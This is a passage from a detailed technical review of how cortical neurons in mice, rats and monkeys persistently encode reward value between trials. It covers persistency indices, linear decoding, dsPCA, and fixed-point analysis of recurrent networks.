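S_shuffled is the average over ten repeats in which the t-values in each bin were randomly reassigned to neurons. S_sorted comes from ranking the t-values in each bin and assigning the highest to the same neuron every time, the second highest to another neuron, and so on. An index of 0 therefore means neurons keep their tuning no better than chance, and 1 means they keep it as well as the t-values in each bin allow.

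Suppose there are three neurons and two time bins:

| Neuron | Early t-value | Late t-value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| C | −4 | −3 | 0.5 |

S_recorded is 4.5. Sorting pairs 6 with 5, 1 with 2 and −4 with −3, so S_sorted is 1.5. The average S over all possible shuffles is 6.5. The index is (6.5 − 4.5) / (6.5 − 1.5) = 0.4, because C keeps its tuning while A and B largely exchange theirs.

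Shuffling and sorting change only which neuron has which t-value, so the scale adjusts for changes in the overall strength of value coding from bin to bin. It does not adjust for sampling error, which alone makes a t-value vary by about 1. A weakly tuned population can therefore score well below 1 even if its code never changes. The formula also works for other variables, and Hattori and Komiyama used it to measure how persistently neurons encoded the mouse's previous choice.

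### Decoding value from the population

A linear decoder reverses the regression. It predicts the value on each trial from the activity of all the neurons together:

predicted ΔQ = b₀ + b₁ · a₁ + b₂ · a₂ + … + bₙ · aₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activities of the neurons, and b₁ to bₙ are the decoder's weights. With 600 neurons, an unrestricted decoder could fit 500 trials perfectly even if the activity contained no information about value. Hattori and Komiyama guarded against this by penalising large weights and by testing the decoder on trials they had not used to train it. They trained it on four fifths of the trials, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every fifth.

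A decoder can use a neuron that isn't tuned to value. Suppose neuron 1 carries value plus some noise, and neuron 2 carries only the same noise. Regression gives neuron 2 a weight of zero, but the decoder gives it a weight of −1, because subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 leaves only value. Regression weights therefore describe how the population's activity changes with value, while decoder weights specify how to combine that activity to read value out.

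Researchers also choose which value to decode. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* describes a separate decoder for each of eleven stages of a trial, eight during the run and three during the outcome. The decoders used LASSO, a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. During the outcome, they predicted the updated value for the next trial better than the value for the current one. Comparing how well the two values can be decoded at each stage can show when the population encodes an update.

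### Training at one time and testing at another

Cross-temporal decoding tests whether a value code persists. Researchers train a decoder at one time and test it, with the same weights, at every other time. Training a separate decoder for each moment wouldn't show this, because those decoders can succeed throughout a delay even if the neurons that carry value keep changing. With 35 time bins, the method gives 35 decoders and a grid of 1,225 accuracies. The diagonal shows accuracy when training and testing times match. High accuracy across a square block means that the same readout works throughout that period, whereas high accuracy only near the diagonal means that the code is dynamic.

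Accuracy may be low away from the diagonal because value has moved to a different pattern or because it is weaker at the test time. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by checking the accuracy of a decoder trained and tested at that time. *Abstract perceptual choice signals during action-linked decisions in the human brain* describes a more formal version, which tests whether the information shared between two times differs from zero and whether it falls below the amount expected if the patterns were identical. If both are true, the code has changed only partly.

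### A stable readout from changing neurons

A stable readout does not require a persistent code in single neurons. Suppose two neurons carry a value *v*, first as (v, 0) and later as (0, v). A decoder trained at the earlier time gives the first neuron a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, so at the later time it outputs 0 whatever the value. But the sum of the two neurons' activity is *v* at both times, so another neuron with equal connections from both would receive a steady value signal.

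If each neuron is equally well tuned while it carries the value, the persistency index for this pair is −1. The index is negative because the neurons always swap roles, whereas a random shuffle would leave them in place half the time. In a large population where value moves to a new random set of neurons, the index would be close to 0.

The stable readout also picks up more noise. If every neuron adds independent noise of the same size, the sum of two neurons has 1.4 times as much noise as one neuron. If ten neurons carry the value one at a time, their sum has 3.2 times as much noise as the one carrying it at any moment.

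Other changes require different weights. If the later pattern is (0, −*v*), subtracting the second neuron from the first gives *v* at both times. If the later pattern is (−*v*, 0), no fixed linear readout works, because the first neuron would need a weight of 1 early and −1 late. In general, a fixed readout exists whenever none of the patterns is a weighted sum of the others. With 600 neurons and 35 time bins, almost any set of patterns meets this condition, so a stable readout trained on all times together is weak evidence of a persistent code. The readout should at least be accurate on new trials despite the noise.

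Enel and colleagues found stable and dynamic value codes in the same neural populations, partly by removing neurons from the decoder one at a time to improve its accuracy.

### Building a coding axis

Targeted dimensionality reduction, which Mante and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses regression weights to build a coding axis and then follows the population state along it. This shows where the state goes as value changes, which decoding accuracy alone does not reveal.

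Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, applied the method to monkeys choosing between two options whose reward probabilities switched once in each block of trials. To find an axis for reversal probability, the chance that the switch had already happened, they regressed each neuron's activity at each time on this probability and on other variables, including choice, reward and trial number. This gave a list of weights, one per neuron, for every variable and time. As the axis for each variable, they used the list from the time when its weights were largest overall. They then made the axes perpendicular to each other and calculated the population's position along each one at every time.

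An axis fitted at the moment of strongest coding gives a clear signal but may not suit other times. Kimmel and colleagues built both a static and a dynamic axis for each variable in a task where monkeys decided whether an offer of zero to eight drops of juice was worth several seconds of steady gaze. They fitted the static axis to the period in which they expected the variable to matter, such as the first half second for the size of the offer, and recalculated the dynamic axis for every time bin. The static axis represents a receiving neuron whose synapses keep the same strength, while changes in the dynamic axis show when such a neuron would lose the signal. Because activity at neighbouring moments is similar in any slow population, they also tested whether the codes were more stable than this smoothness alone would produce.

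Placing axes at right angles can make the readings harder to interpret. Suppose the value difference moves the activity of two neurons along (1, 0) and total value moves it along (0.6, 0.8). If we keep the first axis and replace the second with (0, 1), the value difference no longer affects the reading for total value. But a one-unit rise in total value still moves the reading for the value difference by 0.6. Which reading still mixes the two signals depends on which axis the researchers leave unchanged.

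### Separating value from everything else

A value axis leaves out most of what a population does. Hattori and Komiyama developed demixed subspace principal component analysis (dsPCA) to find the value axes and then describe the remaining activity. The steps are:

1. Average each neuron's activity over a chosen part of the trial, such as the period between the light and the lick.
2. Use regression on these averages to build the axes for the value difference, the chosen value and the total value, as described earlier.
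3. Find all the directions at right angles to the three value axes. With 600 neurons, there are 597 of them.
4. Apply principal component analysis to the activity in these directions. It finds the direction with the most variation, then the direction with the most of what is left, and so on.

In the earlier three-neuron example, value moved the population along (2, −1, 2) and the amber light moved it along (1, 2, 0). With value as the only target, steps 1 and 2 would find the value axis. Principal component analysis would then find the light's direction if the light caused most of the remaining variation, even with no information about the light.

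The remaining directions contain no linear value signal because of how step 3 selects them. The regression weight of activity along any direction is the sum of the neurons' regression weights, each multiplied by that neuron's contribution to the direction. This sum is zero for any direction at a right angle to a value axis. Hattori and Komiyama checked the result on simulated populations of 200 neurons with three graded signals, each carried by 20% of the neurons. Decoders could not recover any of the signals from the remaining directions.

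dsPCA does not force the target axes to be at right angles to one another, as Kim and colleagues did, because doing so would mix signals that the regression had separated. The older, similarly named demixed principal component analysis works only for discrete variables and can spread one variable over several axes. dsPCA can handle value, which is continuous, and gives each kind of value a single axis.

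The averaging in step 1 can hide a dynamic code. If the window includes both times in the two-neuron example, the average pattern is (v/2, v/2) and the value axis points along (1, 1). The reading along this axis is the same at both times, so the code looks stable. Value also changes activity along (1, −1), but with opposite signs early and late, so this part cancels out in the average. A steady reading along a dsPCA axis is therefore stronger evidence of persistence when the persistency index is also high.

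*Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* raises a broader objection to methods that build axes from correlations with task variables. These methods leave out the recurrent interactions that perform the computation, so the axes they find may have no influence on behaviour. They also do not explain what keeps the population's activity persistent.

### Finding resting states

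Researchers can use an artificial network's equations to look for its resting states directly. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this for networks trained to judge whether a written review was positive or negative. Each word can raise or lower the stored judgement, much as each outcome changes a stored value.

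If F is the network's update rule, h its state and N the number of units, the search minimises

q = (1/N) · ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared changes in all units over one step without input. The search holds the connections constant and adjusts the state to minimize q. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the search from many states the network had visited during the task and accepted a state as a fixed point if q was below 10⁻⁸. They found about 500 such points for each type of network.

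The circuit of two mutually inhibiting units shows how this works. With units of 20 milliseconds and steps of 2 milliseconds, the update is

new x₁ = x₁ + 0.1 · (1 − x₁ − w · x₂)

new x₂ = x₂ + 0.1 · (1 − x₂ − w · x₁)

When *w* is 1, q is zero everywhere on the line where the activities add up to 1. At (0.65, 0.55), each unit changes by 0.02 in one step, so q is 0.0004 and the search would continue.

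### Measuring how long a disturbance lasts

The next step is to see what happens near each fixed point. For small disturbances, researchers can replace the update rule with a linear approximation, a table of numbers known as the Jacobian. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which disturbances in particular directions grow or shrink at each step. If an eigenvalue is λ, its time constant in steps is

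τ = |1 / ln|λ||

In the two-unit circuit with *w* at 1, a disturbance that raises both units equally has an eigenvalue of 0.8, so it decays with a time constant of 4.5 steps, or 9 milliseconds. A disturbance that raises one unit and lowers the other has an eigenvalue of 1 and never decays. In the networks that Hattori and Komiyama trained, a trial lasted ten steps, so keeping 90% of a disturbance from one trial to the next would require an eigenvalue of about 0.99.

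Both calculations are necessary because the fixed-point search can accept states that are still moving slowly. If *w* is 0.99, the circuit's only resting state has the two units equal. But when they differ by 0.10, each unit changes by only 0.00005 per step, so q is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is below the threshold. The eigenvalue along the line is 0.999, which corresponds to the two-second time constant calculated earlier. The search would therefore report a row of fixed points even though the circuit cannot hold a value through the pause.

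Maheswaranathan and colleagues also checked that the row of fixed points lined up with the network's output weights, and that inputs carrying opposite evidence pushed the state in opposite directions. They then calculated how much of each input the network would retain. A slow disturbance persists along the right eigenvector, while the left eigenvector determines how much of an input contributes to that disturbance, and the two can point in different directions. In a value network, the left eigenvector would be used to calculate how much a reward changes the stored value after the brief response has died away.

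These calculations describe the network under a fixed input, usually zero, which suits the pause between trials in Hattori and Komiyama's networks. A cue that stays on during a trial could create different resting states, so the researchers would have to repeat the search with that input.

### Testing stability in recordings

Nobody has the equations of a living brain, so Kim and colleagues estimated stability from the recorded activity itself. They divided the position along the reversal-probability axis into short periods and subtracted the mean of each period. If z(t) is what remains, the contraction factor *a* is the number that best fits

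z(t+1) = a · z(t)

A factor below 1 means activity tends to return to its mean, and a factor above 1 means it moves away. Kim and colleagues found factors below 1 early in the trial, consistent with a point attractor. They acknowledge that this does not establish a line attractor, because it does not show whether the resting points on different trials form one continuous line.

In principle, the factor could help distinguish an integrator from synaptic storage. With 20-millisecond steps, an ideal integrator would have a factor of 1 along its value axis, while a synaptic circuit with a time constant of 100 milliseconds would have a factor of 0.82. But the way researchers process spikes also affects the factor. Kim and colleagues counted spikes in 300-millisecond windows that moved forward 20 milliseconds at a time. Neighbouring counts therefore shared 280 milliseconds of data, so independent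 noise alone would produce a factor of about 0.93. Subtracting the mean activity over a short period lowers the estimated factor, because even a freely wandering state stays fairly close to the average of its own path.

Measurement noise also lowers the measured persistence of a value code, as a model in *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network* (Valente, Ostojic and Pillow, 2021) shows. The paper compares two ways of fitting linear equations to recordings. One predicts each neuron's activity directly from the population's activity a step earlier. The other assumes a few hidden variables with their own dynamics and treats the recorded activity as a noisy measurement of them.

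In one simulation, a single hidden variable keeps 97% of its value at each step, which gives a time constant of 33 steps. We applied the same study's formula to its noise levels, assuming neurons with typical weights. With three neurons, direct prediction gives an estimate of only 70% per step, or a time constant of about three steps. With 100 neurons, the estimate is 96%, or 24 steps. Direct prediction and the hidden-variable model agree when there are many more neurons than hidden variables, because the noise then averages out. For recordings of only a few neurons, the hidden-variable model is the safer way to estimate persistence.

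Researchers can calculate eigenvalues for a fitted model as they do for an artificial network, but these may not describe the circuit. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to activity from monkeys that had to use different sensory information in different contexts. A model in which only the inputs changed with context fitted the data as well as one in which the recurrent dynamics changed. The same ambiguity may arise in models of value activity.

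## Recordings in mice and rats

In 2019, two laboratories reported neurons in the mouse cortex that carry value through the pause between trials. Bari, Grossman and colleagues, in *Stable Representations of Decision Variables for Flexible Behavior*, found them in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Hattori, Danskin and colleagues, in *Area-Specificity and Plasticity of History-Dependent Value Coding During Learning*, compared six areas on the upper surface of the brain and found the most persistent signal in the retrosplenial cortex. Later recordings show that this persistence depends on training and on the task, and that some value signals change before any outcome arrives.

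### Value signals between trials

Bari and colleagues trained mice to forage at two reward sites. Outcomes changed the firing rates of prefrontal neurons, and the changes lasted until the next choice. Signals for the difference in value between the sites stayed stable, while signals for their total value decayed. If a circuit stored the left and right values separately and both decayed at the same rate, their difference and sum would instead fade together.

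Mutual inhibition could explain why total-value signals don't persist, since the two-unit circuit described earlier preserves the difference between its units but not their sum. But a change in the sum disappears within tens of milliseconds in that circuit, so a total-value signal that fades gradually would also need a slower process.

Bari and colleagues found only weak value signals in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. If the prefrontal signal were only a plan to lick one side, it should have been at least as strong in the premotor cortex. Some of the prefrontal neurons with lasting signals project to the striatum. *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (2019) reports that orbitofrontal neurons projecting to the striatum also carry a sustained signal for a single variable, integrated value.

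Hattori and colleagues used the two-spout task described earlier. Over weeks of training, rewarded choices from the previous four trials gained the most influence over the next choice. The researchers classed mice as experts after day 15 if the learning rule described their choices well enough. With five parameters, the rule predicted expert choices as well as a 31-parameter regression on the last ten trials. Reducing ten trials of history to two action values therefore lost little information about behaviour.

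The researchers imaged excitatory neurons in the upper layers of the cortex through a glass window over the brain. Each session recorded about 540 neurons in one area, and the expert sessions together recorded 45,007. The last column of the table gives a later result from Hattori and Komiyama, who compared how persistent the code for the value difference was early and late in training.

| Area | Type | Neurons | Fields of view | Mice | Persistence with training |
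|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrosplenial | Association | 10,481 | 17 | 9 | Rose |
| Posterior parietal | Association | 7,703 | 16 | 11 | Rose |
| Posterior premotor | Premotor | 9,759 | 17 | 10 | Rose |
| Anterior-lateral motor | Premotor | 6,721 | 13 | 7 | No significant rise |
| Primary somatosensory | Sensory | 7,576 | 14 | 7 | Not compared |
| Primary visual | Sensory | 2,767 | 6 | 4 | Not compared |

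In the retrosplenial cortex, one neuron responded to any reward, another to a rewarded lick on one side, and a third to an unrewarded lick on that side. The responses of others depended on what had happened on the previous trial. To compare areas fairly, Hattori and colleagues decoded present and past events from the activity of 200 neurons in each. The anterior-lateral motor and posterior parietal areas carried strong signals about the current trial. The retrosplenial cortex carried the strongest signals about choices and rewards two or more trials back, which the brain has to combine to keep a running value. These older signals were weakest in the two sensory areas.

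Decoders also recovered the value difference and the value of the upcoming choice from all six areas with above-chance accuracy. Accuracy was highest in the retrosplenial cortex and slightly lower in the posterior parietal cortex, and it was similar whether the decoder used activity from the pause or from the wait before the lick. Nonlinear decoders were only marginally more accurate than linear ones, so a weighted sum of the neurons' activity captures most of the value information that these decoders could find.

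Hattori and colleagues tested for persistence by projecting activity from other times onto the value axes from the wait before the lick. They concluded that only the retrosplenial cortex held value in a persistent population pattern across trials.

Fluorescence outlasts the spikes that cause it, so imaging can make activity look more persistent than it is. Hattori and colleagues corrected for this, though an imperfect correction would still make activity at neighbouring moments look alike. Bari and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring firing rates, and they also found signals that lasted between trials. But their prefrontal area was not among the six that Hattori and colleagues imaged, so we can't tell from these studies which of the two areas holds value more steadily.

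### How persistence differs between areas

Hattori and Komiyama reanalyzed the 2019 recordings, measuring persistence with the index described in the previous section. Their result for the two-spout task therefore comes from the same mice and is not an independent replication. In every area, more neurons than expected by chance coded the value difference during the wait before the lick. These neurons coded it in the same way whether the mouse then licked left or right, and their activity followed the value difference from trial to trial.

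The researchers selected the value neurons in one 200-millisecond bin and followed them over time. In the retrosplenial cortex, the same neurons continued to separate trials with high and low value differences. In the other five areas, the separation was unstable, and different neurons carried the signal at other times. The retrosplenial cortex therefore had the highest persistency index.

Part of this gap could come from the strength of the signal. Suppose that every neuron in an area codes value with perfect constancy, but that sampling error adds an independent error of about 1 to each t-value. If *s* is the standard deviation of the true t-values across neurons, the index for a large population is roughly

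index = 1 − 1/√(1 + s²)

The index is 0.55 when *s* is 2 but 0.11 when *s* is 0.5, even though the code is equally constant in both cases. A low index is therefore hard to interpret in an area with weak value signals, such as the primary visual cortex. By contrast, slow fluctuations in activity make neurons look more persistent, because the errors in neighbouring bins then resemble each other.

The posterior parietal cortex is a better comparison because value could be decoded from it almost as accurately as from the retrosplenial cortex. Its value code was still much less stable. Signal strength is unlikely to explain all of this difference in stability, although the retrosplenial cortex also had a larger share of value neurons.

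### Changes with learning

The persistence of value coding in an area can change with training. Hattori and Komiyama followed the same populations in the retrosplenial, posterior parietal, posterior premotor and anterior-lateral motor areas, and compared sessions from the first week of training (28,194 neurons) with expert sessions. The value difference code became more persistent with training in every area except the anterior-lateral motor cortex.

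Such a rise could occur because neurons hold their value tuning more steadily or because the value estimates become more accurate. A beginner's choices follow the learning rule less closely, so the estimated value difference is a poorer guide to what the mouse expects. That would weaken every neuron's t-value and lower the index even if the code had been constant from the start. However, better estimates should raise the index in all four areas, and it did not change significantly in the anterior-lateral motor cortex. This suggests a real change in the other three, though an area with a weak signal might not have shown the effect of better estimates.

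Hattori and colleagues also found that the retrosplenial cortex gained signals about trials further in the past during learning, and that this gain was stronger there than in other areas. A mouse needs such signals if it relies on several past rewards rather than only the last outcome.

### A task that needs only the last choice

Hattori and Komiyama then asked whether a different task would make the code less persistent. They trained nine mice for at least two weeks on a task with the same lights, tones, spouts and pauses but a simpler rule. The reward was always on the side opposite the previous choice, whether or not that choice had been rewarded. The mice learned to choose correctly on about 80% of trials. The researchers imaged 24,536 neurons in the retrosplenial, posterior parietal, posterior premotor and anterior-lateral motor areas.

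Action values have little use in this task, so the comparison concerned memory for the previous choice. For each neuron and each 200-millisecond bin, the researchers fitted

activity = β₁ · C(t) + β₂ · C(t−1) + β₀

C(t) is the choice on trial *t*, coded as 1 or −1. The persistency index was calculated from the t-values for β₂, the weight of the previous choice. In all four areas, the code for the previous choice was less persistent in the alternation task than in the two-spout task with changing reward probabilities.

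The alternation task still requires memory, because mice can't do better than chance without knowing which side they last chose. Their success shows that an animal can keep the information it needs through a single pause without a highly persistent code in these four areas. The information might pass from one group of neurons to another, or the mouse might prepare the next lick early and hold that plan outside these areas. Persistence may matter more when a graded quantity has to be maintained over many updates, because any distortion during one pause carries over into the next.

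The comparison is complicated by the equation's lack of a term for value. In the two-spout task, the previous choice is correlated with value, since a mouse that has just licked left probably still values the left side more. A neuron that steadily codes the value difference will therefore also appear to code the previous choice steadily, so some of the extra persistence in this task may reflect value rather than memory for the choice. That would fit the broader claim that the cortex holds value persistently when the task requires it, but it would not show that the persistence of the same memory changed.

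The alternation task also makes the present and previous choices harder to separate. If a mouse alternates on 80% of trials and uses both sides equally, the correlation between successive choices is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. This makes the standard error of β₂ 25% larger than it would be with uncorrelated choices, which lowers the index. Successive choices are correlated in the two-spout task too, so the effect on the comparison depends on how often mice in that task repeated a choice.

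Other evidence for flexibility comes from the prefrontal cortex. *Time-dependent deployment of medial prefrontal cortical representations in male mice* describes recordings during foraging in which the researchers changed the reward contingencies and the interval between choices. The neural representations adapted to the new demands, and the neurons combined past rewards and choices in a way that matched the influence of those events on behaviour.

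### Loops stacked along a value axis

Value persists in the retrosplenial cortex even though most of the activity there is not steady. Individual neurons peak at different moments, and together their peaks cover the whole trial and the pause. Hattori and Komiyama reconcile these facts by separating the value axis from the directions in which activity changes most within a trial. They fitted the value axis to activity from two seconds to one second before the choice, then followed the population from four seconds before the choice to four seconds after.

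The steps below trace a trial in three dimensions, with the value difference on the vertical axis and the two largest within-trial changes on the horizontal axes. The numbers come from the earlier example, in which the value difference starts at 0.10.

1. While the mouse waits, the population state sits at a starting point on the floor plan, at a height of 0.10. On trials with other value differences, it sits above or below that point.
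2. Around the go signal, the state leaves the starting point and begins to move around a loop. Its height still reflects the old value difference.
3. After the outcome, the state moves back towards the starting point. On the way, it climbs if the value difference has risen and descends if it has fallen.
4. The next trial begins from nearly the same place on the floor plan, but at a height of 0.29 after a reward or −0.01 after a failure.

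Over many trials, the loops stack into a cylinder. Position around the loop shows how far the trial has progressed, and height shows the value difference. A receiving neuron that responds only to height can track value throughout the trial without information about time. In the primary visual and somatosensory areas, the paths for different values crossed. The same state could then accompany one value early in the trial and another later, so a receiving area would also need information about time to determine the value.

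The informative result is that the paths stayed in order along the value axis for eight seconds, although dsPCA computed the axis from only one of those seconds. The right angle between the value axis and the other axes follows from the method, because dsPCA always makes them perpendicular. The closed loops are also unsurprising, because any activity that changes during a trial and returns to its starting state before the next one will trace some kind of loop.

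The evidence also establishes the direction of the update better than its size. The researchers averaged the return paths separately for trials on which the value difference rose and trials on which it fell, and the paths bent in opposite directions. This is consistent with an update driven by prediction errors, but it does not test whether an error twice as large moves the state twice as far, as it would in an integrator with linear responses.

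Comparisons of the same populations early and late in training showed that the cylinder emerged as the mice learned. Hattori and Komiyama contrast it with a helix found in the supplementary motor area of monkeys, where activity advances in one direction during repeated movements. In the retrosplenial cortex, the state can move up or down the value axis, so it stays within a limited region however long the session lasts.

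To test whether a persistent code would help a receiving circuit, the researchers trained artificial recurrent networks to extract the value difference from the mouse recordings, using 240 neurons at a time. They then sorted or shuffled the neurons' activity in each time bin, much as the persistency index does with t-values, without changing the total amount of value information in any bin. Sorting generally made the extracted value more accurate, especially where persistence had been low, and shuffling made it less accurate, especially in populations that had been highly persistent. Persistent codes are therefore easier for networks of this type to decode, but the result does not show that any area of the mouse brain decodes value in this way.

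### Rats that learn a depletion rule

Value in the two-spout task changes mainly after outcomes. The 2026 preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, by Sun, Comrie and colleagues, examined a task in which rats can also learn to expect changes before they see them. Four rats ran through a maze with three Y-shaped patches, each with two reward ports. The ports started with reward probabilities of 20%, 50% or 80%. While a rat went back and forth within a patch, the probability fell with each visit, and it recovered only when the rat went to another patch.

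The preprint is inconsistent about how much the probability falls. Its main text gives a reduction of 80% per visit, but its task diagram shows the probability multiplied by 0.8, and the behavioural model also uses 0.8 as the true factor. With a factor of 0.8, a probability that starts at 80% falls to 64%, 51% and then 41% over three visits.

The rats had spent one to two weeks in the maze without depletion. On the first day with depletion, their choices mostly followed recent rewards. By days five to seven, they often left a good patch for a brief visit elsewhere and then returned, even when the brief visit had yielded a reward. Sun and colleagues inferred each rat's beliefs from its choices with a model that included an adjustable depletion factor. The factor started near 1, meaning no expected depletion, and fell towards 0.8.

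The researchers looked in the brain for the switch value, which is the value of the best other patch minus that of the current one. Like the value difference between two spouts, it compares options, but its meaning changes whenever the rat moves to another patch, because that patch becomes the current one.

Probes in the medial prefrontal cortex recorded 70 to 500 neurons a day. In each rat, between 30% and 90% of them changed their activity with the switch value. Most of these neurons scaled a response they already had. For example, a neuron that fired halfway along the path might fire more strongly there when the switch value was high, while its firing elsewhere did not vary with value. Different neurons carried value at different points, and together they covered the whole journey.

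The decoders for the eleven stages of a trial explained between 15% and 60% of the variation in switch value. They did best before the rat committed to a path. In all four rats, the decoded value also predicted whether the rat would stay or leave.

### A reset before the outcome

The clearest effect of learning appeared when a rat re-entered a patch it had earlier depleted. Suppose the rat left when that patch was worth 0.30 and the best alternative was worth 0.50, a switch value of 0.20. If it simply remembers those values, the switch value is still 0.20 on its return. If it expects the patch to have recovered to 0.65, the switch value is 0.50 − 0.65, or −0.15. (The fitted model also scales the values and adds a preference for staying.)

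The decoded switch value dropped on re-entry, before the rat reached the port and learned the outcome. The drop grew with learning in three of the four rats. In the fourth, it was already large on the first day, perhaps because that rat forgot old values quickly or learned the rule within hours. Neither of the circuits that Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues compared would produce this reset on its own, because both change their stored values only through prediction errors and gradual forgetting. The rat's brain must either add another signal when the rat enters the patch or recalculate the value from the rat's location and recent visits.

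The size of the drop may be partly an artefact of decoding. Sun and colleagues measured the switch value at departure with decoders for the first half of the run, and on re-entry with decoders for the second half. The second set was less accurate, and less accurate decoders of this kind give estimates closer to the average. Since the switch value is unusually high at departure, it would appear to fall towards the average on re-entry even if it had not changed. This effect does not as easily explain why the drop grew with learning, unless the difference in accuracy also grew.

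A second result avoids the problem because it compares the same stages of two successive trials. On the first day, a reward in a newly entered patch lowered the decoded switch value, which would fit the reward making the patch seem better. By the later days, the value rose after a reward, consistent with the rat expecting the patch to yield less over time. All four rats showed this change. After single-trial visits, 147 rewarded and 115 unrewarded, the switch value rose by similar amounts whether or not the rat had received a reward.

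Learning changed how the population's value signal moved after events, but the average strength of value coding in single neurons did not change systematically over the same days.

### Do the value axes align across stages?

The single-neuron results suggest that many of the eleven decoders relied on different neurons. If value only scaled the responses of neurons that fire one after another, the value axis would change direction during the journey, and a higher switch value would widen the loop of activity instead of lifting it.

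Sun and colleagues did find some displacement like that in the retrosplenial cortex. When they averaged trials by how many visits remained before the rat left the patch, the paths formed similar loops, displaced in order along a direction roughly perpendicular to the loops. When they included activity from the moments before each run, the paths formed a spiral. Some of the value signal may therefore point the same way throughout the run. But anything else that changes over successive visits, such as the time since the rat entered the patch, would put the paths in the same order. The researchers also chose the plot axes and viewing angles to bring out the value gradient.

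The study tested alignment numerically by comparing the decoders' axes with the main directions of population activity. The axes from the start of the run and from the outcome period both aligned better with the plane of the second and third principal components than with the first component. This does not establish how well the two axes align with each other, because two directions in the same plane can be at right angles. The decoded value also stayed largely constant across the early stages, but each stage had its own decoder, so this does not establish alignment either. Cross-temporal decoding, which tests a decoder trained at one stage on activity from another, would show how well the axes align.

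LASSO also makes a direct comparison of decoder weights less reliable. When several neurons carry similar information, it tends to keep one and give the rest a weight of zero. Two stages with the same underlying code could therefore have quite different decoder weights. Axes built from regression on each neuron, as in dsPCA, would suit this comparison better.

Sun and colleagues distinguish their spiral from the retrosplenial cylinder, which Hattori and Komiyama attribute to a persistent code separate from other signals. In the rats, value was mixed with progress through the maze. The difference may be due to the brain area, the species or the behaviour. Between choices, a head-fixed mouse spends most of the time waiting, while a rat spends much of it running. The brain area alone is an unlikely explanation, because Bari and colleagues found steady prefrontal signals in mice.

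### The same code on different days

Zhang et al. and Ottenheimer et al. tracked stable codes for juices and odours across days. Lasting connections between neurons could alone explain this stability, even with no activity between trials.

In the two-spout task, no cue recalls the action values, so stability across days has a different role. It allows a receiving area to keep the same connections from one session to the next, while the value itself starts afresh with each day's rewards. In earlier work that Sun and colleagues discuss, value representations in the orbitofrontal cortex converged on a stable axis over days as animals became proficient at a two-armed bandit task. Animals therefore seem to acquire this axis with practice.

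### Storage or a copy

An area can carry a lasting value signal without storing the value, because it may receive the signal from another area. Hattori and Komiyama used an atlas of mouse brain connections to trace the outputs of the retrosplenial, posterior parietal and posterior premotor areas. These areas project densely to one another and more sparsely to the anterior-lateral motor cortex and the two sensory areas, where value signals were weaker and less persistent. This pattern is equally consistent with a memory shared across the three connected areas and with a memory stored in one of them while the other two receive the signal from it. Hattori and Komiyama's simulations suggest that even unspecific connections could spread some of the signal further.

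The timing of changes after an outcome might help to distinguish an area that stores value from areas that copy it, because a copy should change later than its source. But each imaging session covered only one area, so the timing of updates cannot be compared between areas on the same trial. The 200-millisecond bins would also be too long to show the short delays between connected areas.

An area's decoded value can predict the rat's next choice even if the area does not determine that choice. An area that only receives a copy of the value would predict the choice nearly as well as the area that determines it. The conference poster *Photoinhibition of the medial prefrontal cortex alters decision-making during foraging behavior* treats the causal role of the medial prefrontal cortex as unclear, despite the stable value signals there. Hattori and colleagues briefly inactivated the retrosplenial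 cortex, which selectively impaired the mice's use of past rewards.

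## Recordings in monkeys

A value signal that lasts between trials could come from a line attractor, changed synapses or another brain area. Kim and colleagues looked for signs of an attractor in recordings from two macaques over eight sessions. Eight electrode arrays in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer surface of the frontal lobe, recorded 573 to 1,023 neurons at once (median 706).

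### One hidden reversal

Each session had 24 blocks of 80 trials. A monkey began a trial by looking at a central point for 400 to 800 milliseconds. Two pictures then appeared, one on each side, and the monkey chose by looking at one of them. After it had held its gaze there for half a second, it had a 70% chance of a reward if it had chosen the better option and a 30% chance if it had chosen the other. Once per block, between trials 30 and 50, these odds swapped without any signal.

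In some blocks, the odds of reward depended on which picture the monkey chose, and in others on which side it chose. The monkey had to work out which kind of block it was in. Because the pictures changed sides at random, a monkey in a picture block could not know where it would look until they appeared, so any earlier signal about the better picture was not simply a plan for an eye movement. In the two-spout task, value is much harder to separate from a plan to lick. Bartolo, Saunders and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex*, recorded from the same area during the same task and found that, during the pause and the fixation period, some neurons already signalled the picture the monkey would choose.

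### Reversal probability is not action value

A monkey that learns only action values lowers an option's value after each failure and switches when the other option's value is higher. A monkey that knows the reward probabilities will swap can infer how likely they are to have swapped already. Each failure on the initially better option multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each reward on it divides them by the same factor. Both strategies combine outcomes over several trials. The monkeys tended to stay with one option until a few trials after the swap and then change abruptly, which fits inference better than gradual learning.

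The table follows a monkey that fails three times with option A and then gets two rewards from option B. It assumes a 5% chance at the start that the swap has already happened, values of 0.70 and 0.30, a learning rate of 0.3, no forgetting, and no swap during these five trials.

| Latest outcome | Chance that the swap has happened | Value difference (A − B) | Value of the option just chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
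| Start | 5% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| A, no reward | 11% | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| A, no reward | 22% | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| A, no reward | 40% | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| B, reward | 61% | −0.27 | 0.51 |
| B, reward | 78% | −0.42 | 0.66 |

Activity along the reversal-probability axis rose until the trial on which the monkey switched, then fell. The probability that the reversal has already happened should keep rising after the switch, since a reward from B is further evidence for it. The Bayesian models that Kim and colleagues describe give a slightly different quantity, the probability that the reversal happened on a particular trial, which does peak and then decline.

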